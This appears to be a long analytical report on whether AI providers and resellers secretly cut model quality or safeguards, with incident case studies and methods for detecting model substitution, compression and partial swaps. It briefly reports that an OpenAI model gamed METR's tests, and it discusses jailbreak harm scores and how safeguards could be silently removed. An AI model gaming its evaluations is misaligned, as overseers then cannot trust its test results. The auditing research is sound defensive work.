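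These losses are not evidence that OpenAI has made hidden cuts. They don't even show that it has a strong incentive to make them, because its investors are paying for future profits that a scandal could destroy. A company about to run out of money would care more about immediate savings, but OpenAI held more than $73 billion in cash and securities at the time of its first-quarter results.

Competition is also intense among small models. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) lists Muse Ember at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, the same prices as Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. When three companies charge the same, each can earn more per token only by lowering its costs.

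Models with equal token prices can still cost different amounts per task. At maximum effort, Muse Ember and Haiku both scored 36 on Artificial Analysis' index, but Muse Ember cost $0.14 per task and Haiku cost $0.41, probably mostly because Haiku used more tokens. At its next-lower effort setting, Muse Ember scored 34 and cost $0.12 per task. A provider that charges a flat fee could save about 14% by quietly lowering effort in a similar way, and many customers would not notice a two-point drop.

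Safeguards can also take up a larger share of a small model's cost. A separate checking model with 4 billion parameters adds about 6% to the computation of a 70-billion-parameter model but 50% to that of an 8-billion-parameter one. A host that competes on price with a small model therefore has much more to gain by switching off its safeguard, if it uses this kind of checker instead of a probe.

### Where hidden cuts are most tempting

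Competition puts especially strong pressure on companies that host the same open model. Their products look identical, so they compete mainly on price and speed, and a reseller can switch between them from one request to the next. They are also easier to check than developers with private models, because anyone with enough hardware can download the original weights and compare the answers. If nobody checks, thin margins and easy switching give a host more reason to quietly trade safety for lower inference costs than a developer with a popular model of its own has.

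Hosts are more tempted to trade safety for lower costs when customers don't stay long, but a reseller can partly offset this. The law firm might use a particular host only once, while the reseller sends that host thousands of requests a day and can stop if it finds a problem. This gives the host a reason to keep the reseller satisfied, but only on what the reseller checks, such as speed and failures.

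A shortage of chips removes much of the discipline that competition provides. A host with a waiting list can replace any customer who leaves, so it loses little if it is caught using a cheaper variant, and it can immediately sell the capacity that the variant frees. Its customers may have nowhere else to go, because its rivals are full too. Tsoy lists limited capacity among the reasons a firm may stay with its original developer, since serving an extra customer becomes very expensive for other developers.

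Competition does least for people who are not customers. The travel agencies invest in safety because accidents cost them money (*b* in Tsoy's formula). If an agency's chatbot helps someone write phishing emails to strangers, and no customer or regulator holds the agency responsible, *b* is zero for that kind of harm, so the agency's target for preventing it is also zero, however many rivals it has.

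## What have providers been found doing?

In at least five incidents between August 2025 and July 2026, customers of Anthropic or OpenAI got something other than the service they thought they were using. The causes included software bugs, safeguards and a reported cut in reasoning. In the same period, the developer of a popular open model tested the companies that host it, and academic researchers tested a group of unofficial resellers.

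### Three bugs at Anthropic

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers were getting worse. On 9 September, Anthropic announced on its status page, in *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found and fixed two bugs. One had affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, with a greater impact in the last week. The other had affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. By Anthropic's count, 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 were affected during the worst hour, on 31 August. Willison (2025) noted in *Anthropic status* that an earlier set of bugs had affected two larger models, Opus 4 and 4.1, for 56.5 hours.

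In its full account on 17 September, Anthropic listed three faults. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system picked lower-quality responses more often than it should have. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and a customer who asks for Sonnet 4 can't tell which will process the request. Each kind needs its own software, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that outside developers saw running Claude across all three as one of the main difficulties.

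Users noticed the problem before Anthropic understood it, and their detailed reports helped the company find the bugs. Its own tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also stopped engineers from reading most of the conversations in which something had gone wrong. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes both explanations and adds that the company's reputation for reliable service had suffered notably.

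Many users had suspected Anthropic of lowering model quality at busy times to save money. The company replied, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." Outsiders cannot check this, but the faults are consistent with it, since stray characters and broken code save a provider no money. On its status page, Anthropic also ruled out deliberate cuts in quality for "other factors". Both statements concern model quality and do not mention safeguards.

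### Less reasoning and shorter answers

Anthropic received a second run of complaints in spring 2026, this time about its coding agent, Claude Code. It traced them to three changes, which it describes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results with much less delay on most tasks, and it also made subscribers' usage limits last longer. Anthropic explained the change in a message in the product, and users could switch back. When people complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent, Anthropic added a notice at startup and made the effort selector more visible, but most users stayed on medium. Anthropic restored the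 higher default on 7 April.

Of all the changes at the two companies, this one comes closest to what economists call undertreatment. Anthropic gave speed and usage limits as its reasons and did not mention its own computing costs, which lower effort would also have reduced. But it disclosed the cut to its customers.

On 26 March, Anthropic began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The stored computation for those sessions had expired, so deleting the reasoning made them cheaper to resume. The deletion was supposed to happen once, but a bug repeated it at every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude worked with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw Claude forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

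The bug probably cost Anthropic money, because each deletion forced the servers to process the text again. Anthropic believes this is why some users' limits ran out faster than expected. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments made the problem hard to reproduce, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause. They fixed the bug on 10 April.

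On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Its newest model, Opus 4.7, tended to write at length, which helped on hard problems but used more tokens. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and removed the instruction on 20 April.

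Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic started investigating in early March but at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. In its explanation, Anthropic wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models." This may be true of the models themselves, whose weights did not change. But customers get the whole serving configuration, and on 4 March Anthropic knowingly chose one that it had measured as slightly less intelligent.

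Anthropic's account covers intelligence and coding quality but not whether lower effort affected refusals. This omission matters because effort had a large effect on how gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model, handled disguised harmful requests in the tests.

OpenAI also investigated complaints about its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* describes how the company added a feedback command, planned extra tests across its combinations of hardware, and moved all staff to the same setup customers used. In April 2026, Anthropic likewise promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code. Engineers who use a different version from their customers can miss a fault that affects every customer.

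### Safeguards that changed answers without notice

In February 2026, one of OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks rerouted some requests for the company's coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, to the older GPT-5.2. The safeguard rerouted some of these requests by mistake, and users got no notice that a different model was answering.

The purpose was safety, and there is a good reason to keep a model that is skilled at hacking away from suspicious requests. Still, a programmer whose harmless request triggered the safeguard chose one model and received another. Had OpenAI made the same switch to save computing time, the programmer would have seen the same thing. The change in model therefore reveals nothing about the motive. OpenAI handled this more openly later: according to the system card for GPT-5.6, published in July 2026, OpenAI gives users an option to retry a prompt on a less capable model.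 (A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards.)

Anthropic went further in June 2026, when it covertly limited how much Claude Fable 5 would help develop the most advanced AI models. The system card disclosed the limit, but Anthropic did not tell users when it affected their requests. Anthropic reversed the policy within days.

A covert limit can harm a user more than an open refusal, which at least lets them know to use another model or do the work by hand. A user who gets a deliberately weaker answer may believe it, and may drop a good idea because a test that Claude helped write seemed to show that the idea failed. The disclosure in the system card could help only users who had read it and guessed that it applied to them. It also gave critics something specific to object to, which may be why this policy lasted days while the first of the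 2025 bugs lasted a month.

In both cases the provider gave up some quality for what it saw as more safety, the opposite of the trade you would expect from the economics. But the cases show that developers can give selected users a weaker answer without telling them. A provider could use the same methods to cut costs.

### The hidden effort value of GPT-5.6 Sol

In late June 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, at first for partners vetted by the government. Within two days, some ordinary Codex users were reportedly getting it while the menu still showed GPT-5.5. In the blog post *GPT-5.6 Sol Cheats the Test*, which draws on users' reports, Vaughan (2026) says these users suspected that OpenAI was experimenting on part of its traffic. They identified the model mainly by its "Juice value", a number in the hidden system prompt that appears to set reasoning effort.

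If the reports are right, these users received a more capable model than the one they had picked. Sol scored 88.8% on the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1, while GPT-5.5 had scored 82.7% on the test's previous version. But the evaluation organisation METR had found that Sol gamed METR's tests to a record degree. A programmer who had learned how far to trust GPT-5.5 would then have been unknowingly relying on a model more inclined to cheat.

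OpenAI released Sol widely in July, and many subscribers quickly ran out of usage. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI conceded that the most expensive settings had been too easy to select (The Decoder, *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch*). OpenAI reset the limits twice in one day and began adjusting the default settings. On 12 July, Sottiaux announced that OpenAI was temporarily removing its five-hour usage limit and making Sol "more efficient across the board" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). The exact effect was still "to be quantified and shared".

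That month, the hidden effort value for Sol reportedly fell from 960 to 128 during a test that OpenAI had not disclosed. OpenAI had reason to economise because demand was high, it had just lifted a limit, and subscribers paid the same fee however much the model reasoned.

The evidence for a hidden cut is weaker than it looks, though. Users can't read the system prompt, so they depend on what the model writes about it, and a model can get its own configuration wrong. If many users found the same two values, it would be less likely that the model made them up. Even if the values were right, an 87% drop in the setting does not mean that the model reasoned 87% less or that its answers got worse by any particular amount. Sottiaux's announcement had also promised greater efficiency without explaining its source, which could have included lower effort, faster software or both. If OpenAI did lower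 the effort, it hinted at a change without giving customers the information they needed to judge it.

### Hosts of Kimi K2

Developers of open models lose control over how others serve them. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K2 models and then received complaints that the models worked badly on other companies' servers. Many concerned tool calls, the structured instructions an agent uses to search a file or run a program, which fail if they are malformed.

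Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own service. One measure is whether the host's copy makes a tool call on the same requests. It combines precision *P*, the share of the host's calls that Moonshot's service also made, and recall *R*, the share of Moonshot's calls that the host also made, into a single score:

*F*1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

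Model output is partly random, so even Moonshot's own service doesn't match itself perfectly across repeated runs. It averaged 76% for the K2 Thinking model and 84% for K2 0905, so Moonshot set the pass marks at 73% and 80%. The other measure is the share of tool calls in the correct format.

The table gives some of the results from 15 November 2025. The last two rows are free programs that hosts use to run models.

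| Service | K2 Thinking: matching calls | K2 Thinking: correct format | K2 0905: matching calls | K2 0905: correct format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Reference | 100% | Reference | 100% |
| Fireworks | Pass | 100% | Pass | 100% |
| DeepInfra | Pass | 86.9% | Pass | 100% |
| Together | Pass | 84.6% | Pass | 72.0% |
| NovitaAI | 72.2% (fail) | 96.5% | Pass | 100% |
| Chutes | 68.1% (fail) | 83.0% | Pass | 96.7% |
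| Groq | Not listed | Not listed | 69.5% (fail) | 100% |
| Nebius | Not listed | Not listed | 50.6% (fail) | 84.5% |
| vLLM | Pass | 87.2% | Pass | 76.0% |
| SGLang | Pass | 95.5% | Pass | 73.1% |

Two of the 11 outside hosts failed to match Moonshot's tool calls for K2 Thinking, and two of 12 failed for K2 0905. NovitaAI missed the threshold by less than a percentage point. Nebius was much further off, with its copy of K2 0905 making 644 tool calls to Moonshot's 1,274. On K2 Thinking, the copy at Chutes made almost twice as many calls as Moonshot's.

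These differences in quality are real, but they don't show that any host was cheating. Four hosts put only 72% or 73% of K2 0905's calls in the correct format, close to the scores of vLLM and SGLang. The most likely explanation is that they ran similar software without the step that forces the model to follow the format. An engineer who tried K2 on vLLM found the result "broken" from the start, according to vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, while Moonshot's own service made 1,286 tool calls without a single format error. The two hosts that failed on K2 Thinking passed on K2 0905, which suggests a problem with a particular setup more than a policy of serving cheap copies.

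Moonshot largely agrees. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, it attributes a significant portion of the odd test scores to hosts or users choosing the wrong decoding settings, which control how the model picks each token. It also found widespread differences between its own service and others. Moonshot competes with these hosts for customers, so it has some interest in that conclusion, but it published its test program and half of the test requests, which lets hosts check much of the work.

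The newer version of the verifier adds tests of images, mathematics and coding. Moonshot included long mathematics problems because they expose faults in the attention cache and damage from quantization that short tests can miss. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each. None of the listed tests measures refusals, so a host could pass them all with a copy of the model that had become much more willing to answer harmful requests.

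Some people in the business are convinced that hosts cheat. In *Kimi vendor verifier*, a Hacker News discussion, someone who runs a gateway called Glama wrote that it had removed all outside hosts because some were "obviously lying about their quantization". The comment offers no proof. If Glama did remove them all, honest hosts lost its business along with the dishonest ones, much as owners of good used cars lose buyers in Akerlof's market.

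### Resellers that may sell one model as another

The best evidence of undisclosed substitution comes from unofficial resellers. OpenAI, Google and other developers charge prices that some researchers can't afford, and they don't sell in every country, so intermediaries offer well-known models at lower prices and without regional limits. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call these services shadow APIs in *Real Money, Fake Models*. Unlike OpenRouter, the services don't disclose where they send their customers' requests.

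Zhang and colleagues found 17 shadow APIs by searching the code behind published research. These services appeared in 187 academic papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. In the initial sample, 21 of the 92 projects that used language models over the internet relied on at least one shadow API. Many of the researchers who used these services specialized in language models, but they published results without establishing which model had produced them.

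Zhang and colleagues then tested three popular services, which they call A, E and H. Each offered the same eight models, for 24 combinations. A fingerprinting test, which compares a model's answers to chosen questions with those of known models, matched 11 of the 24 (45.8%) to a different model from the one on sale. Another three looked like the right model but differed from it by an unusual amount. These are the 11 mismatches:

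| Model on sale | Service | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A and E | GLM-4 9B, a small open model |
| GPT-4o-mini | H | Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model |
| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma 2 9B, a small open model |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A and H | DeepSeek-Chat, which doesn't reason first |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A | An older version of DeepSeek-V3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | A | GPT-4o, a larger model |
| GPT-5-mini | H | GPT-5, a larger model |
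| Gemini 2.0 Flash | A and E | Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model |

Six of these look like clear downgrades that would save money. Four matched small open models, and two matched a version that doesn't reason. Another four matched a larger or newer model, which a reseller is unlikely to choose to cut costs. Those may be fingerprinting errors, or the reseller may have used whatever it could buy cheaply at the time. A quarter of the 24 is therefore a better estimate of how often customers seem to have got something cheaper and worse.

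The test was fairly accurate on services that Zhang and colleagues set up themselves, wrongly flagging 3% of honest cases and missing 5% of substitutions. At that rate, 24 honest cases would produce fewer than one false alarm on average. But a real reseller may add its own instructions or settings, which could cause more errors.

Ordinary quality checks would have missed some of the downgrades. On a test of advanced science questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 44.6% and its apparent substitute, Qwen2.5 7B, scored 42.9%. Only harder mathematics problems separated them clearly, with GPT-4o-mini scoring 14.4% and Qwen2.5 7B scoring 3.3%.

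A service could also pass the fingerprint test and still give much worse answers. All three services seemed to offer the real Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it scored about 37% on medical exam questions through them, compared with 83.8% through Google. The three services did almost equally badly, so they may have shared a supplier or a faulty setting, but Zhang and colleagues say the scores cannot establish the cause.

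Models accessed through resellers gave more harmful answers on some tests and less harmful answers on others. Zhang and colleagues used four kinds of jailbreak and had another model score the answers, with higher scores meaning more harm. GPT-5-mini scored 0.02 through OpenAI and 0.04 through service A on one attack, and 0.01 and 0.05 on another set of requests. The ratios are large, but all four scores are low. The largest changes were decreases in harm. On an attack that writes the request with its letters in reverse order, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through Google but 0.67 or 0.68 through the resellers. The resellers' version may have been worse at reading reversed text or giving useful instructions, rather than safer.

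Zhang and colleagues use "deceptive model claim" to mean a mismatch between the model a service advertises and what the fingerprint shows. They do not say that the resellers meant to deceive anyone. A reseller may itself have paid for the advertised model and received another from its supplier.

Even so, these services have little future business or reputation to lose. Fifteen of the 17 belong to individuals whose identity customers can't verify. Two had closed by the time of the measurements, and four had closed by the time the paper appeared. The results for three services are weak evidence about the other 14, and weaker still about official resellers that publish their routes.

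### The cases side by side

The table sorts the cases by their apparent cause.

| Case | Apparent cause | Saving for the provider | Effect on quality or safety | What customers knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August–September 2025: serving faults | Bugs | None apparent | Worse answers | Nothing until Anthropic found the bugs |
| Anthropic, March–April 2026: lost reasoning | Bug in an efficiency measure | Probably negative | Forgetful, repetitive agent | Nothing until after the fix |
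| Many Kimi K2 hosts, November 2025 | Mostly software and settings, as far as anyone can tell | Unknown | Faulty tool calls; safety untested | Moonshot's published scores |
| OpenAI, February 2026: GPT-5.2 in place of GPT-5.3-Codex | Safeguard | Not the stated purpose | Older model, sometimes by mistake | No notice for some users |
| Anthropic, June 2026: limits on Claude Fable 5 | Safeguard | Not the stated purpose | Less help with AI development | System card only |
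| Anthropic, March 2026: lower default effort | Speed and usage limits | Likely on subscriptions | Slightly worse answers; effect on safety not reported | Notice in the product |
| Anthropic, April 2026: length limit | Shorter answers | Possible | 3% drop on one evaluation | Explanation after the reversal |
| OpenAI, July 2026: lower effort value for GPT-5.6 Sol | Reported test | Likely, if the report is right | Unmeasured | General promise of efficiency |
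| Shadow APIs, 2025–2026 | Apparent substitution | Likely in about a quarter of combinations | Often worse answers; safety scores up and down | Name of a different model |

None of these is a documented case of a provider secretly weakening safety to save money. The shadow APIs come closest, because some of them appear to have sold cheap models under the names of expensive ones. But their safety scores did not fall consistently, and nobody has shown what the sellers intended. At the two large developers, the hidden changes to safeguards made the service stricter, and the change in effort confirmed by Anthropic was public.

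Developers also spend visibly on safety. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for jailbreaks that work on any request. This suggests that the company cares about safeguards. However, OpenAI reported the search in the system card, where customers and regulators can see it and give the company credit. A provider could cut back the checks that run on each request after release without them noticing.

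### What silence and complaints can show

If providers were secretly making cuts that clearly worsened answers, someone would probably have found out by now. The lack of a proven case of secret safety cuts is much weaker evidence that none have happened.

Suppose there is an even chance that a certain provider has been making a hidden cut for the past two years, and nobody has discovered one. If *q* is the chance of discovery in a month, a real cut would have stayed hidden for 24 months with probability (1 − *q*)²⁴. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the provider is cutting is now

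(1 − *q*)²⁴ / [1 + (1 − *q*)²⁴].

Suppose the probability that a provider has made a cut starts at 50%. With the invented detection rates used earlier, a smaller model with clearly worse answers has a 20% chance of discovery each month, so two years without a discovery would lower that probability to less than 0.5%. For a compressed copy that answers equally well but refuses less, the monthly chance was 0.5%, so the same two years would lower the probability only to 47%. The 50% is arbitrary, but two years without a discovery should hardly change any starting probability for this kind of cut.

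The known cases are also a biased sample. Programmers use Claude Code and Codex all day, compare notes online and can see whether their code runs, so faults in those products come to light quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published long explanations of such faults. A missing classifier in a little-used service would attract no such attention. Because people find bugs and deliberate cuts at different rates, the table doesn't show that bugs are common and deliberate cuts are rare.

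User complaints are also poor evidence, because they appear whether or not anything has changed. A model gives different answers to the same question, so some users will get several bad ones in a row by chance. In July 2026, Sottiaux put the number of active users of Codex and ChatGPT Work at 6 million. If one user in 1,000 gets such a run in a given week, and one in ten of those writes about it, there will be 600 complaints that week about a service that is as good as before. People who have read the complaints may blame the next wrong answer on a secret cut. Other users get more wrong answers because they have started giving the model harder work.

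Users can be right about a decline but wrong about its cause. In both of Anthropic's episodes, users correctly noticed a problem, but those who blamed a single deliberate cut were seeing the effects of several unrelated changes, some of them accidental. The most helpful complaints were specific and included an example that engineers could reproduce.

Complaints are least useful for detecting safety problems. A programmer notices when an agent forgets what it was doing, but hardly anyone reports to a provider that its model answered a request it should have refused. The people who might complain about the result, such as recipients of a more convincing phishing email, don't know which model wrote it.

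## What can users detect from outside?

Users can see the text a service returns, how long it takes to arrive and whatever the provider reports about it. The table ranks these signals, weakest first, by how well they expose a hidden change to the model.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions | A large drop in quality on familiar tasks | The cause, and most small changes |
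| Model name returned with the answer | A switch that the provider reports | A switch that the provider hides |
| Response time | A sudden change in how the service runs | Whether the cause is a smaller model, better software or lighter traffic |
| Token counts | Added instructions, missing reasoning, a model from another family | Compression, or a swap between close relatives |
| Benchmark scores | A clear loss of ability on the benchmark's tasks | A swap between models with similar scores |
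| Repeated fixed prompts | Which known model the answers most resemble, and changes over time | Changes too small to alter that match |
| Token probabilities | Small changes, including compression | Any change, if the provider withholds or falsifies them |
| Statistical comparison with a trusted copy | Any difference that is large enough for the sample | The cause, and whether the service is worse |

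None of these signals shows whether a provider is running a classifier that lets ordinary requests through.

### Names, times and token counts

A provider usually returns a model name with each answer. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) treats this name as evidence to keep but not as proof, because the provider controls it. The name helps most when the provider is honest, because it will then show when a router has moved a request to another model.

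Response time is hard to interpret because better software or light traffic can speed up answers, just as compressing the model can. But a user who logs response times for weeks can at least see when something changed and then run a stronger test.

Token counts can help users detect which model a host is running. Models from different families split text into tokens differently, so the number of input tokens billed for a given message depends partly on the model. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) used this to check a host on OpenRouter that offered Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The host billed 20, 43 and 24 input tokens for three short messages, the same counts as hosts of Google's Gemma 4 31B. Llama 4 Maverick normally uses 15, 40 and 21. When Parikh asked the host's model its name, it answered "Gemma 4" in two of three attempts.

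On the day of the main audit, Parikh also sent ten requests for Maverick and let OpenRouter choose the host. Four of the ten responses had Gemma's token counts. Parikh reported the finding to the host and OpenRouter on 14 October 2026. OpenRouter reproduced the token counts from its own records. The host replied that it was serving Meta's official 8-bit release but did not address the counts. By 20 October, OpenRouter no longer listed the service. The evidence that customers got the wrong model is strong, but it does not show whether the host intended this.

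Output token counts can show whether a model is reasoning. Of 15 services offering DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 had the model reason on at least 99% of Parikh's calls, three on none and one on 38%. Some hosts may have chosen a different default, but a customer who picks this model by name may get it with or without reasoning. Token counts show much less about compression, because a compressed copy splits text into tokens the same way as the original.

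Benchmark scores measure something buyers care about, but different models can get similar scores. In the earlier tests of unofficial resellers, GPT-4o-mini and its apparent substitute scored less than two percentage points apart on advanced science questions.

### Repeated questions

Parikh's main method is to ask a model for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell" and "Name a poet". Most models answer many of these similarly, but each also has its own tendencies. If one model often answers "petrichor" where the others answer "lavender", then "petrichor" is evidence that the answer came from that model. Parikh recorded how often each of 94 models gave each answer, then matched new answers to the model most likely to have produced them. Forty answers identified the right model 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% for guessing.

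In October 2026, Parikh applied the method to 96 services on OpenRouter that together offered 13 open models. The answers matched the advertised model in 92 cases. Of the other four, one was the host that apparently served Gemma, and another was probably running the right model with its reasoning switched off. Parikh could not resolve the remaining two.

Outright swaps therefore seem uncommon among the hosts that OpenRouter lists, and much rarer than among the unofficial resellers. But a match shows only that no other model in the collection fits the answers better. When Parikh compared services that offered the same model, 22 of the 96 differed significantly from the others, including 18 that had matched the advertised model. A compressed copy would often pass the matching test, since it usually resembles its original more than it resembles any other model.

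### Comparing a service with a trusted copy

To find smaller differences, a user needs to compare the provider's answers with those from a copy of the model known to be genuine. For an open model, that copy can be the developer's published weights running on the user's own hardware. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, framed this comparison as a two-sample test, which estimates whether two sets of results could have come from the same source.

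1. Choose some prompts. Gao and colleagues took 25 short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages and asked the model to continue each one for up to 50 tokens.
2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from the trusted copy and ten from the service, using the same settings. This gives 250 answers from each.
3. Compare answers to the same prompt in pairs, and count the positions at which both have the same character.
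4. Calculate the average similarity between two trusted answers (*A*), between two answers from the service (*B*), and between one of each (*C*). The test score is *A* + *B* − 2*C*.
5. Mix all the answers together, split them at random into two new groups and calculate the score again. Repeat this many times. If the real score is higher than 95% of the random ones, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

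In an invented example, two trusted answers agree at 12 positions on average, two answers from the service agree at 14, and a trusted answer and a service answer agree at 10. The score is 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. If both sets came from the same model with the same settings, the three averages would be about equal and the score would be close to zero.

In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against changes such as quantization and hidden watermarks. Swaps between models were generally easier to detect. A harder version of the test, which compares characters instead of tokens, detected every swap except some within the Llama family. It detected a switch between the 8-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama 3.1 in 75% of trials. This exception matters because a host that wants to save money might well choose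 a smaller model from the same family.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies, each offering one of four Llama models. They flagged a service only if it differed from both the full-precision weights and the 16-bit version. They flagged 11, including all four of Perplexity's. These results are unlikely to be due to chance, because the test used a 1% significance level and a service had to fail at least five of ten repeats to be flagged. Testing the most expensive service cost between $0.14 and $0.93, depending on the prompts. Gao's co-author Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose services passed every test. Gao and colleagues disclose this and say that no provider saw the results before publication.

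The 11 services that failed were not necessarily cheating, or even giving worse answers. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but its sample answers were unusually alike. A setting that makes answers less varied could have caused the difference without any change to the weights. Services that were further apart in the test also tended to differ more in accuracy on coding problems, but the relationship was only moderate.

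### Quantization and partial swaps

Cai and colleagues compared several ways of checking a provider and found serious limits in those that use only text. Text classifiers and benchmark scores can easily miss quantization, because the compressed model writes much like the original. Equality tests catch many cases where the provider replaces the model entirely, but they are weak when it sends only some requests to another model. Token probabilities allow a stronger check, but not every provider returns them.

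Partial swaps are hard to detect with the equality test because, if a share ε of the answers comes from another model, the expected score is only ε² times what it would be for a complete swap. Diverting 10% of requests therefore leaves 1% of the signal.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, designed a method called IRIS to estimate the share of diverted requests. It asks the model for random digits or coin flips. Models are poor at producing random sequences, and each is poor in its own way. IRIS treats an answer as suspicious if it would be unusual for the advertised model. If *a* is the share of suspicious answers from the genuine model, *b* the share from the substitute and *f* the share from the service, the estimated share of diverted requests is

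(*f* − *a*)/(*b* − *a*).

For example, if 5% of genuine answers, 65% of the substitute's answers and 23% of the service's answers look suspicious, then about 30% of requests are going to the substitute.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin tested this on mixtures they created from 17 real models. When they knew the substitute, their estimate of the diverted share was typically off by about four percentage points. With 80 requests, IRIS detected a 30% diversion 85% of the time, but a 10% diversion only 30% of the time and a 5% diversion 11% of the time. These averages leave out 54 of the 272 pairs of models, whose answers differed too little for a reliable test. Many of those pairs were closely related models, which are plausible substitutes for a provider that wants to save money.

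IRIS can partly distinguish a model swap from a changed setting. It estimated the share of requests diverted to another model at 4% after a small change in temperature (the setting that controls how varied the answers are) and at 53% after a complete change of model. The true shares were 0% and 100%, so the estimates are useful mainly for telling the two cases apart. A change in reasoning effort is harder to distinguish from a swap. Going from minimal to high effort gave an estimate of only 14% but still set off the alarm in 61% of trials, compared with 78% for a different model, so an alarm alone doesn't show whether the model or the effort changed.

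Zhang, Zhang and Qin do not treat reduced reasoning as a target, because they assume per-token billing. A customer with a flat subscription would have to look for reduced reasoning another way, such as tracking the number of reasoning tokens used on fixed prompts, if the provider reports it.

IRIS could also tell apart the two hosts in 14 of 15 pairs serving the same open model, often at different precision. One host's 4-bit copy of a DeepSeek model was easy to distinguish from another's 8-bit copy, while two hosts' copies of Llama 3.3 70B in different 16-bit formats gave nearly identical results. However, hosts that advertised the same 8-bit precision also differed, in one case completely. If the law firm chooses Llama 3.3 70B at 8 bits, its answers may therefore still depend on the host, since the two 8-bit hosts in this comparison gave measurably different answers.

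To isolate the effect of precision, Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared 4-bit and 16-bit copies of three small Qwen models on the same kind of request. With a sequence of 16 random bits, 35% of the answers from the compressed 0.6-billion-parameter model looked suspicious, as did 74% from the 1.7-billion model and all from the 4-billion model. This suggests that outsiders can detect compression, at least in small models, when they have a genuine copy to compare with.

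### Honest differences between hosts

Sensitive tests also flag honest hosts, because a host may add its own system prompt or choose a different temperature without changing the model. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added system prompts to genuine models and found that the test from *Model Equality Testing* wrongly flagged 67% of them. A related test from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, which compares a service with a genuine copy running locally, wrongly flagged 53%.

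Wang and colleagues instead offer a model several tools that do the same job, such as Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, and record which one it picks. Added instructions rarely change the model's choice, and the false alarm rate fell to 7%. The test also distinguished all 630 pairs of different models they tried.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, deals with the same problem for partial swaps. A changed setting slightly changes how likely every answer is under the genuine model, while a partial swap leaves most answers normal and makes a few very unlikely. The method adjusts for the general shift, then counts the answers that still stand out. When TokenRhythm adjusted the two older tests to tolerate honest differences in settings, neither caught any 10% swaps with 200 requests. API-TAIL caught at least 69% of them in 13 of 16 set-ups, and its false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for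 each of 26 honest services. But it caught none in one set-up where the substitute was the previous version of the same Qwen model.

API-TAIL's list of legitimate settings includes differences in precision, so it is a poor tool for catching a host that quietly compresses its model. A stricter test would catch more compression but also flag more hosts for harmless changes. The right test depends on what the host promised. If it advertised 16-bit weights with no added instructions, a buyer can fairly use the stricter test.

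Wu and colleagues divide possible provider behaviour into five classes: honest differences in software or settings, undisclosed quantization, occasional degradation of the service, substitution of another model (perhaps under a false name), and selective treatment of tests. A provider that can recognise tests can treat them differently, so passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one.

A service that is only sometimes degraded can look fine on average, so Ventor-QTest measures both the average difference from a trusted service and how far the worst runs deviate. Wu and colleagues compared six outside services for a DeepSeek model with DeepSeek's own and found that all six differed significantly on average. DigitalOcean had one of the smallest average differences but the most extreme runs. On a test of computer tasks, it succeeded on 82.6% of the quarter of tasks that involved the least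 work by the model and 13.6% of the quarter that involved the most. This is only weak evidence that occasional faults matter more in long tasks, because longer tasks are usually harder for any service and DigitalOcean's gap from the comparison service did not grow steadily with length.

### Why a loss of safety is harder to detect

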